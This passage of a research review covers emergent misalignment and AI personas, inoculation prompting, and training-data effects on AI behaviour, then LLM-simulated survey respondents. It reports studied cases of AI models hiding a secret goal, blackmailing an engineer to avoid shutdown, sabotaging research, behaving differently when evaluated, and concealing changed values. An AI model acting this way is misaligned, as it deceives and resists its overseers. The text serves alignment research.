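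The calculation also leaves out a fourth character, who sabotages code but is kind in every other way. This character would write insecure code as often as the malicious one, so if it starts out ten times less likely, it stays ten times less likely however many examples the model is trained on. The spread of misbehaviour to other subjects therefore depends on how probable pre-training has made each character. Soligo and colleagues describe broad misalignment as an easily reached solution. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) similarly proposes that this solution is easy to reach because the persona directions already exist before fine-tuning.

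### Inoculation prompting

The rule gives a simple explanation for the control in which users request insecure code. If all three characters would comply with such requests 90% of the time, their probabilities stay at 94%, 5% and 1% however many examples the model sees. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for actual bullying would teach the child to bully.

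Inoculation prompting applies the same idea on purpose. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, added an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example and removed it before testing. GPT-4.1 trained this way on insecure code showed much less emergent misalignment, but it still learned to write insecure code.

The wording of the instruction matters. An instruction that told the model its code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention errors did not. This shows that adding arbitrary text during training is not enough.

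However, Tan and colleagues propose an explanation that does not need characters. Training changes a model most when the model gave the training example a low probability. Suppose a model gives a bad answer a probability of 1% without the instruction and 90% with it (invented numbers again). The training penalty for that answer falls from 4.6 to 0.1, so there is much less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. One of their experiments seems to need no explanation in terms of character. All the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. With "You always speak in Spanish" added during training, GPT-4.1 learned to write in capitals but went on answering in English.

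Another experiment used invented characters. Researchers first taught a small model that Bob speaks Spanish and Alice writes in capitals, then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Adding "You are Bob" to the training prompts reduced the model's later use of Spanish about as much as naming the language directly. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. A persona can therefore make an answer less surprising to the model, as a plain instruction can. The persona explanation looks like a special case of the explanation by surprise, in which the model expects an answer because of who is speaking.

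If surprise is what matters, a prompt should work better the more strongly it brings out the unwanted trait before training. Wichers and colleagues tested this in a parallel paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), using training that favoured playful, brief answers. When they asked for brevity during training, the model later kept almost all the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. Some prompts that brought out a trait too strongly left the model with less of it than before. This is harder to test for emergent misalignment because safety training interferes. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for harmful behaviour often fail to produce any, perhaps because the model rejects them. An instruction to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

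Inoculation does not fully remove the trait. Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with the inoculation prompt, and found that an instruction about writing code could still bring out misaligned answers, even though it did not mention malice. This surprised them, and the school-play analogy would not lead us to expect it either, since a child who played the bully should not start bullying again on seeing a stage.

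### Errors that no character would make

Many mistakes that AI assistants make do not look like a character's mistakes, which seems to count against the view that assistants behave like characters from their training text. For example, models with advanced mathematical skills have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 or miscounted the letters in "strawberry". Marks and colleagues reply by comparing this to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50 °C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better, but is still writing a character in either case. The error would count against their view only if the words served some other purpose, such as sending a coded message to readers.

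The reply is reasonable for counting letters, which is hard for language models. It works less well for self-contradiction. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out in its reasoning that this was correct, but answered that it was incorrect and then took that back. Marks and colleagues guess that the model combined two conflicting expectations, that the Assistant is knowledgeable and that it says "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. They compare this to an actor with inconsistent stage directions. But if any odd answer can count as a character badly played, it is hard to say what would refute the theory.

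They also point out a possible bias in the evidence from inside models. Features learned in pre-training may be easier to interpret than those learned later, in which case researchers would mostly find features reused from pre-training. Earlier studies did find some features that exist only after post-training, under 1% of the total in one case. These often relate to refusals or to questions about the model's emotions, so they could be important despite being few. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) starts from the base model instead. If post-training only selects and refines a persona, the base model should already have all the ingredients of the Assistant's behaviour, so researchers can ask how much of that behaviour a base model explains.

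The largest open question is whether anything besides the persona drives behaviour. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the language model has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. In between, training might produce a simple mechanism that switches between personas. For example, suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a liar, or it could learn to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. Either would deceive the user, but in the second case no character would be lying, so a search for signs of dishonesty in the persona might find nothing.

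One of their experiments shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect what the model writes for other speakers. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a probability puzzle (heads) and a plan to poison a city's water (tails). The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many variants, it favoured the task the Assistant prefers, while its base model gave each side about 50%. The model may have goals of its own, or the Assistant's traits may have affected how it writes other speakers. The authors do not think their evidence settles which explanation is right.

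*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) argues that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent an emergently misaligned model's new persona will be, or whether that persona fully explains the model's behaviour.

### Predicting misalignment from distance

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the talk of evil personas. In their account, fine-tuning affects a question more the closer it lies to the training examples in the model's activations. Before any harmful training, they recorded the activations $h_q$ for each test question and the average activations $\bar h_{\text{train}}$ for the training prompts, and computed the distance

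$$d(q) = 1 - \cos(h_q,\ \bar h_{\text{train}})$$

They then fine-tuned the models and had an LLM judge score the harmfulness of their answers to 822 questions from real chats. Across twelve combinations of model and training set, answers to nearer questions were more harmful, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so nearer questions had been hardly more likely to get harmful answers.

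The figure overstates how predictable single answers are, because the researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions with similar distances, which removes much of the variation. They also reported the layer with the highest correlation, although the pattern held across many layers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) independently supports the main finding by showing that activations before fine-tuning can predict which questions will later get misaligned answers.

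Li and colleagues then compared fine-tuning with making a model evil through its prompt, using either a direct instruction or eight harmful example answers. If fine-tuning only switched the model to a general evil persona, distance should matter about equally in all three cases. The table gives the correlation between distance and harmfulness.

| Method | Qwen3.5 27B | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Olmo 3.1 32B | Gemma 3 27B |
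|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.86 | −0.64 | −0.65 | −0.84 |
| Instruction to be evil | −0.08 | −0.28 | −0.66 | 0.69 |
| Eight harmful examples | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Fine-tuning gives a consistent pattern, unlike the prompts, but this difference does not hold in every model. In Olmo, the effect of the evil instruction depends on distance just as much as the effect of fine-tuning does.

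Other results fit the persona account less well. The researchers rewrote training sets so that the same content appeared either as advice or as code, and the code versions caused only about half as much misalignment. On the persona account, dangerous medical advice should suggest much the same character in either form. The direction of the change inside the model also varied with the training set. In Olmo, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%, whereas removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%. This is strong evidence against a single direction for evil that all harmful training strengthens. It is less of a problem for the account given by Wang and colleagues,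 who found several persona features in GPT-4o and noted that the insecure-code model had the most unusual mix.

A question's distance from the training data predicts whether a fine-tuned model will misbehave when answering it, but doesn't explain why the misbehaviour is hostile. A question about a husband that lies near the insecure code could just as well get a careless answer. The persona account offers an explanation, which is that people who secretly sabotage code are more likely to be malicious in general. Distance also doesn't easily explain the result of the control experiment, in which users ask for insecure code. The test questions are the same and the training prompts are still about code, so most distances should be similar, but only the model trained on unrequested insecure code becomes broadly misaligned.

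The persona account needs to drop the idea that one evil character answers everything. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) mixed insecure code with examples of good behaviour and fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on the mixture. DeepSeek-V3.1 then looked aligned in the standard test whatever the proportions, but when the prompt mentioned coding, it gave more misaligned answers the more insecure code it had seen. The GPT models showed the same rise under a coding prompt. Marks and colleagues can accommodate this, since in their model training leaves a range of possible Assistants and the context helps to determine which one appears. However, we can use distance, but not their rule, to predict which contexts will bring out the bad ones.

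The most plausible reading is that personas explain what kind of misbehaviour spreads, and similarity to the training examples explains how far it spreads. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that harmful fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to keep personas apart, in addition to changing the Assistant. It proposes training a model on harmful examples while forcing it to keep answering questionnaires in other personas as it did before. If the Assistant still became harmful while the other personas stayed distinct, emergent misalignment would not require this damage.

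A direct test of the persona account against the distance account would use two training sets with the same bad answers, at the same measured distance from the test questions. Only one set would give the speaker an innocent reason for the answers. If only distance mattered, both sets would cause equal misalignment. If the persona account is right, the set with the innocent reason should cause much less misalignment than the other.

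## What models take a typical AI to be like

Training an assistant on examples of insecure code or bad medical advice changes its character. Descriptions of AIs might change it too, because the assistant learns during post-training that it is an AI, and its training text includes plenty of these descriptions. Many fictional AIs are murderous, such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator. A model trained on such text may expect AIs to deceive people or resist being switched off, and then behave that way when it speaks as an AI. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025), Alex Turner warned that even blog posts predicting that powerful models will have bad goals could make such goals more likely, and he called for experiments to test this.

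### Paperclips, ancestors and a blazer

Marks and colleagues collected examples of assistants that seem to draw on familiar types. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning for it, ending with "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips" and a plan to keep this hidden, then gave the user a harmless answer. An AI whose overriding goal is to make paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged this goal.

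In other examples, models talk more like a human than a fictional AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained sugar cravings by what "our ancestors" needed. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. If these examples reveal how the models represent the Assistant, that representation draws on several types of speaker. This would fit Lu and colleagues' conclusion that the Assistant Axis comes mainly from helpful human characters.

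Single examples are weak evidence, however. The planted opening had already established that the AI had a secret goal, so the model only had to make up what the goal was. Its answer shows that it has learned the cliché, but not that it would pursue a secret goal without the prompt. Similarly, nearly everyone who has written about sugar cravings is human, so a model could pick up "our ancestors" as a standard phrase without representing the speaker as human. People also report such examples because they are striking, so the reports are a poor guide to how often they occur. To find out whether text about AIs causes a behaviour, researchers have to change that text in the training data and train the model again.

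### Learning from a description alone

Self-fulfilling misalignment can only happen if a model can learn to behave like a character from statements about that character. Berglund and colleagues tested this in *Taken out of context* (2023) by fine-tuning models on descriptions of invented chatbots. One model's training data said in many different wordings that the assistant Pangolin answers in German, but included no examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that makes Pangolin, so the model had to combine two facts from its training.

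Marks and colleagues report a similar result from 2025, by Hua and colleagues, on a newer model called Llama Nemotron. Hua and colleagues trained it on documents stating that Llama Nemotron adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects) to Python code only when someone is evaluating the model. It then added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. This is harder than answering in German on request, because the model must also recognise when the description applies.

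In both experiments, the researchers invented a harmless habit, so the model had little other evidence about it. By contrast, a model's training text contains huge numbers of conflicting statements about how AIs behave.

### Changing what the training text says about AIs

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared models that differed in how much they had been trained on text about AIs. Each had 6.9 billion parameters. The models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining. The four main versions were:

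1. A baseline trained on ordinary text.
2. A model trained without most text about AIs. A list of terms flagged 9.3% of the pre-training data, including passages about sinister non-human minds, and the researchers replaced it with repeats of other documents.
3. A model trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of documents in which AIs behave badly.
4. A model trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of documents in which AIs behave well.

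Other language models wrote the added documents in the style of research papers, news reports, textbook chapters and film summaries. Each document describes an AI that faces a dilemma and chooses either the good or the bad action, and explains why the AI rejected the alternative.

The test had 4,174 questions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from material on AI safety. Each question describes a dilemma and offers two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The prompt told the model that it was an AI assistant. The researchers asked each question in eight formats, which included both orders of the answers. For 2,671 questions, they had generated documents about similar situations, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 had no matching documents.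 The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AIs removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AIs made the model choose the misaligned action less often, which suggests that ordinary web text leads models to expect worse behaviour from AIs. But the filter also removed neutral and favourable text about AIs. Without any text about AIs to learn from, the model may have answered more as a decent person would.

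Adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised the rate by only 6 points on questions with matching documents and not at all on the others. Guessing, or always picking the first option, would score 50%, so even thousands of documents per question did not lead this model to clearly predict that AIs misbehave. The result for removing text is therefore better evidence that bad depictions do harm.

Documents about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, and it carried over to questions without matching documents, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular dilemmas. However, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions, and the good options may sound alike. A model could learn to pick the option that sounds responsible without expecting an AI to act responsibly in a longer task.

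The documents had little effect on the AI's general personality, as measured by a multiple-choice test of traits such as openness and extraversion. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs did lower scores for psychopathy and Machiavellianism, but another model, trained on filtered text plus documents about badly behaved AIs, scored lowest on such dark traits. If that model had simply imitated the AIs in its training text, it would have scored high.

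### What survives post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose it 9% of the time, a gap of 25 points, down from 36.

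The model trained on examples of badly behaved AIs ended up with a lower rate of misalignment than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of that behaviour. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of base-model training, some of the increase in misalignment survived post-training. Adding good examples in only the last 1% of base-model training gave a rate within about 2 points of the rate from adding them throughout.

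The effect may also return after post-training appears to have reduced it. An earlier summary of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that further fine-tuning on harmless data moved the models back towards their rates after midtraining. This would help a model trained on text about well-behaved AIs but harm one trained on text about badly behaved AIs. However, training on text about well-behaved AIs did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

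The study was a controlled test of cause and effect, but it used small models and short questions. Each version was trained only once, so some differences could be due to chance. The post-training lacked the now-standard stage that rewards step-by-step reasoning, and its safety examples mostly concerned dangerous requests from users. The tests measured deception and power-seeking by the AI itself, so post-training aimed at those problems might have left a smaller gap.

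### Adding admirable AIs

Marks and colleagues propose adding stories of admirable AIs to the training text as role models. They consider this especially useful for traits that human characters seldom need, such as being comfortable with having no lasting memory, or coordinating with many copies of oneself. Anthropic has written a constitution describing the character it wants Claude to have, which Marks and colleagues see as partly an attempt to create a new type of AI character.

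Tice and colleagues added 5,219 public-domain stories, rewritten to include a kind AI. In their *Huckleberry Finn*, for example, Huck has a steadfast AI companion. These stories reduced misaligned choices far less than the documents about dilemmas did. One possible reason is that most of a novel is plot and scenery. Another is that a small model may not be able to apply lessons from a story to a decision about its own shutdown.

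Anthropic had more success with larger models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents explaining the constitution and stories about AIs that follow it. The stories gave the characters' reasons as well as their actions, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. In tests of whether a model would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with using those documents alone.

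The improvement also persisted when the researchers trained a model further by rewarding harmless behaviour. But that training encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents did, so the result doesn't show that the improvement would survive rewards for something else.

### A partial failure to replicate

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment on three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs and another on 230,000 about badly behaved ones. The third copy skipped this step. All three were then trained with rewards for correct answers in mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, but received no safety training.

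On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. On more realistic chat tests, the model trained on text about good AIs and the one trained on text about bad AIs mostly scored about the same, though the second did better on a test of concern for human well-being. On tasks where the models had to take actions, all three models' average scores did not differ significantly. Both kinds of text raised some chat scores above those of the untreated model, so text that discusses AI misbehaviour may help whether the AI in it behaves well or badly.

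Only one result matched Anthropic's. In a blackmail scenario, the model trained on text about good AIs behaved better than the one trained on text about bad AIs. The other results may have differed for several reasons. Some of Anthropic's documents described Claude by name, while OpenAI used scenarios about fictional AIs. The rewards in later training also differed. OpenAI adds that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that documents about AI tests could make a model better at recognising a test, which would distort its scores.

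### How much does the type matter?

In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that pre-training is a minor influence on an assistant's values. The group points out that Claude mostly behaves as its developer trained it to, and not like the Terminator. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which Hu and colleagues trained Claude on fake documents. Claude cheated more on a difficult task when the documents had described it as a cheat, but even simple post-training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the difference.

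This is good evidence that post-training can override a description in the situations it covers, but weaker evidence about other situations. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude's early safety training, which was mostly chats, did not cover models acting on their own, so the models fell back on what they had learned about AIs from science fiction. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The safety training seems to have become partly tied to the name, and to have left the model playing other AIs more like the general type. Nobody has traced the behaviour to science fiction.

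Descriptions are also a less efficient remedy than example conversations. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which it gives users thoughtful advice about ethical dilemmas. The model's average rate of misbehaviour on three tests fell from 22% to about 1%, even though no AI in the conversations faces a dilemma of its own. The conversations show the assistant reasoning well, which seems to teach the model the assistant's character more directly than a story about another AI does.

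### Reciting rules and following them

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that learns to talk like an admirable AI also acts like one. They invented a world where AI dispatchers assign crews to trading ships, and trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter for sharing out work fairly. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter's choice was later not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

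The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the assignments (2%) replaced by ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, however, it could still recall the charter and stated a preference for rules over profit about as often as before, so asking such a model about its values would not reveal the change.

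The size of the drop is less surprising if fine-tuning works as evidence about a character. An example where both motives lead to the same choice favours neither. The 164 clear examples are much more likely to come from a dispatcher who cares about profit, so they can outweigh a large amount of description. But developers can't easily guarantee that post-training contains no such examples.

Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples, all of which were consistent with the charter. Training on the charter documents raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing a dispatcher applying them. Description alone was enough for Pangolin's German, but it works less reliably for rules that a model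 must apply to new cases.

Anthropic's results are more encouraging. Among the models that Kutasov and colleagues trained on the constitution, those that recalled it better also tended to behave better in the blackmail test. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5, so even a model trained extensively to be Claude does not apply everything it has learned about Claude to itself.

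## Simulated survey respondents

Opinion surveys record how thousands of real conservatives, graduates or pensioners answered, so a model's imitation of these types of people is easier to check than its imitation of an AI assistant, which has no real counterpart. Researchers can describe one of these respondents in a persona prompt, ask the model the same questions and compare the answers. They call a collection of such simulated respondents a silicon sample.

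In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle and colleagues introduced the idea of using a language model to simulate survey respondents. According to *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026), Argyle's team gave GPT-3 backstories with detailed demographic information about Americans, and for some surveys and groups its answers came close to the real distributions. If this worked in general, a few minutes of computation could replace months of fieldwork. Market researchers already use these simulated respondents, called silicon samples, to test messages and estimate demand.

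In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated answers varied too little, that the relationships between them differed from those in human data, and that results changed with the wording of the prompt and with model updates. The two findings are compatible because they rest on different standards of fidelity. The models also differ. GPT-3 had no training on human feedback, but all the studies below test post-trained models, and Kang and colleagues found that post-training often makes models worse at imitating human users. None of these studies compares a base model with its post-trained version.

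### Guessing one person's answer

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested silicon samples on two large surveys with the same method. They took ten questions from the General Social Survey of Americans, on subjects such as happiness, abortion and confidence in banks. They also took 16 questions from the World Values Survey that people in 63 countries had answered, such as how important God is in their lives on a scale from 1 to 10. For each question, they picked about 100 real respondents and gave each respondent's profile to four models. The American profiles listed age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party.

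One prompt format asked for the single answer this person would give. The other asked for the probability of each possible answer, and the researchers counted the most probable one as the model's guess.

The researchers compared the models with predictors that use no language model. The main one, the demographic lookup, finds real Americans with the same education, race, sex and political views as the respondent and predicts their most common answer. If fewer than 20 people match, it uses a broader group. For the World Values Survey, it matches on country, education and age. They built the lookup from half of the respondents and tested it on people from the other half. The table gives the percentage of answers that each method predicted exactly.

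| Method | US survey, single answer | US survey, distribution | World survey, single answer | World survey, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 58.3% | 17.0% | 26.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 58.9% | 23.6% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 50.9% | 17.9% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 58.2% | 24.9% | 26.7% |
| Demographic lookup | 58.9% | 58.9% | 38.8% | 38.8% |

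No model beat the lookup. On the American survey, the best models roughly tied with it, but a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each demographic attribute, reached 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, every model trailed the lookup by at least 11 points. These figures exclude unusable answers, which makes the smaller models look better than they were. When asked for a distribution on the World Values Survey, Llama 3.1 8B gave an unusable answer 85% of the time and Haiku 40% of the time.

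Exact matches are a questionable standard for a simulation. If 60% of a group answer yes, a predictor that always answers yes is right 60% of the time. A faithful simulation of the group answers yes 60% of the time and is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). This doesn't explain the two Claude models' mismatches, however. On the American survey, they changed fewer than 3% of their single answers when the researchers reran the same prompts, so they were giving a fixed best guess for each profile rather than imitating the spread of answers within a group.

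The distribution prompts allow a fairer test with the logarithmic penalty used in pre-training. On the American survey, the average penalty was 0.84 for Sonnet and 0.81 for the demographic baseline. On the World Values Survey, it was 1.88 for Sonnet and 1.85 for the baseline. On both surveys, the baseline's probability for the true answer was typically about 3% higher than Sonnet's, for example 44.5% instead of 43.2%. A scoring rule based on squared errors showed a larger gap on the World Values Survey (0.81 for Sonnet and 0.74 for the baseline, where lower is better). Sonnet is therefore worse than the baseline, but by less than the 11-point gap in accuracy suggests.

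The baselines also had the advantage of learning from thousands of real answers to the same question they had to predict, and silicon samples are meant to make such data unnecessary. If a survey has already asked a question, consulting its results is cheaper and more accurate than asking a model. Nobody can build a lookup for a new question, so a model that comes close to the accuracy of one could still be useful. The benchmark can't show how close a model would come on new questions, because all its questions are old and models may have been trained on the published results.

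Taday Morocho and colleagues tested whether a persona prompt improves a model's guesses about survey answers. They had two small models predict how more than 2,300 Americans answered 31 questions from the World Values Survey, once with a persona of up to eight demographic attributes and once without. Llama 2 13B matched 37.0% of the real answers without a persona and 36.6% with one. Qwen3 4B matched 39.1% without and 39.8% with. Random guessing would match 27.3%. The persona made the most difference in very small groups, such as the four farm owners, where chance also affects the results most.

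Both models are weak by current standards, and the researchers ran each prompt only once. But we should expect a small gain if demographics only weakly predict how one person will answer. A persona prompt does more harm if the model's answers depend on attributes that have little to do with the real answers.

### Asking for a distribution

Silicon samples do better at reproducing how a whole population divides over a question. Chen and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. When the models gave single answers, the average mismatch was 0.056 to 0.090 on the American survey and 0.23 to 0.38 on the World Values Survey. It fell to 0.011 to 0.023 on the American survey and, except for Llama 3.1 8B, to 0.037 to 0.046 on the World Values Survey when the models gave distributions instead.

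A model that always gives the most common answer leaves out everyone who disagrees, but it can still produce the right percentages when the prompt asks for a distribution. The poor result for single answers therefore doesn't mean that the model lacks information about the range of opinions. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* cites a 2025 study by Meister and colleagues that also found models better at describing the opinions of groups than at simulating their members.

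The wording and layout of the prompt also affect the answers. Reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10% of the Claude models' single answers on the American survey, and rewriting the profile as a sentence instead of a list changed about 9%.

A model can estimate a population's overall opinion correctly while making large errors about the groups within it. Suppose two parties are equally large, and 55% of one and 45% of the other agree with a statement. A model that puts these figures at 90% and 10% will still correctly estimate that half of the population agrees.

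### The stereotyping index

Chen and colleagues measured how much depends on the group with a statistic called eta squared:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar x_g - \bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is one person's answer as a number, $\bar x$ is the average of all answers, $\bar x_g$ is the average in group $g$, and $n_g$ is the size of that group. The denominator is the total variation in the answers, and the numerator is the part due to differences between the group averages. $\eta^2$ is 0 when all groups have the same average and 1 when everyone in the same group gives the same answer.

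The stereotyping index is the model's value minus the human value:

$$\Delta\eta^2 = \eta^2_{\text{model}} - \eta^2_{\text{human}}$$

A positive index means over-determination.

If agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as 0, the overall average for the two parties above is 0.5. Each person's answer is 0.5 away from that average, so the total variance is 0.25. If 55% of one party and 45% of the other agree, each party's average is 0.05 from the overall average, so the variance between parties is 0.0025. Dividing this by the total variance gives an $\eta^2$ of 0.01. If 90% and 10% agree, each party's average is 0.4 from the overall average, so the variance between parties is 0.16 and $\eta^2$ is 0.64. A model that simulated a 90/10 split when the real split was 55/45 would have a stereotyping index of 0.63, even though its overall percentage of agreement would be correct.

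The most extreme case in the American survey was confidence in banks, where political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's answers but up to about 67% in a model's. If two parties were equal in size and opinion were evenly split overall, 1.5% would correspond to 56% of one party and 44% of the other agreeing, and 67% would correspond to 91% and 9%. In the real survey, the share of people with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. On whether women should stay at home, political views explained about 10% of the variation among people and 60 to 69% in the models.

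The median index for single answers on the American survey was much lower, between 0.03 and 0.08 depending on the model. Some of this may be an effect of sample size. If 100 people are divided into seven groups at random, the groups still explain about 6% of the variation on average, or (7 − 1)/(100 − 1). The researchers calculated the human values from the full survey, where this effect is negligible, but had only about 100 simulated people per question. Resampling those 100 people to get confidence intervals does not remove the bias, but the bias is too small to explain a value of 67%.

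The researchers repeated the analysis with a measure of association that doesn't treat answers as numbers. On the American survey, the association was clearly stronger for Sonnet than for people in 22 of 40 combinations of question and group. The paper's summary describes over-determination in nearly every combination, but this result gives it weaker support.

More capable models did not do better. When asked for distributions, Sonnet had a higher median index than the smaller Haiku on both surveys (0.104 versus 0.059 on the American one). The problem therefore also occurs when models aren't giving their best guess for each person.

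Errors of this kind matter to anyone who uses a silicon sample to compare groups. Real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points on whether people should provide for themselves or the government should take more responsibility, but Sonnet's simulated respondents differed by 74. A campaign that relied on the simulation would plan around a large educational divide that real respondents did not show.

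### Opinions that fit together too well

*Latent-Predisposition Personas* (Bang, Kim and Min) avoided the sample-size problem by comparing simulated and real samples of the same size. It also tested how a person's opinions on different subjects relate to each other, which the stereotyping index does not cover.

The researchers used three American surveys. One had 14 questions on climate policy, bank regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, and most of its respondents answered it again ten days later. The others were the 2024 General Social Survey and a survey on federal spending. Each persona consisted of an age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. For Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 26B, the researchers recorded the probability of each answer option and used these probabilities to draw one answer per person at random. In the table, 1 means the simulated sample matches the human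 one.

| Model and survey | Correlation between unrelated issues | Gap between parties | Spread within parties | Variation explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, five policy issues | 1.73 | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Qwen, General Social Survey | 2.36 | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Qwen, federal spending | 1.58 | 1.55 | 0.87 | 2.74 |
| Gemma, five policy issues | 2.80 | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| Gemma, General Social Survey | 3.23 | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.21 |
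| Gemma, federal spending | 2.04 | 1.76 | 0.62 | 3.70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, five policy issues | 4.65 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |

Simulated respondents' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' care, were about 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's, and party explained about 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the simulated answers. When the researchers compared two human samples, these ratios were between 0.98 and 1.20. Party therefore seems to determine simulated answers much more than real ones, at least in these models and surveys.

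GPT-6.1 Sol had the most extreme value in every column, but the researchers had to query it differently. They used a coding tool that doesn't reveal answer probabilities, and the model answered all 14 questions for each person at once. Seeing its earlier answers could have led the model to give later answers consistent with them, which would raise the correlations. It is less clear why this would also make the parties' answers differ so much on each question.

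Party accounts for part of the excess correlation. Suppose two parties are the same size, and 90% of one and 10% of the other support each of two policies. Suppose also that within each party, a person's view on one policy doesn't predict their view on the other. Across both parties, the two opinions still have a correlation of 0.64, because one opinion helps predict the person's party, which helps predict the other opinion. If support is 55% and 45% instead, the correlation is only 0.01. In this simple case, the correlation equals $\eta^2$, so a model that exaggerates party differences on every issue will also make otherwise unrelated opinions correlate too strongly.

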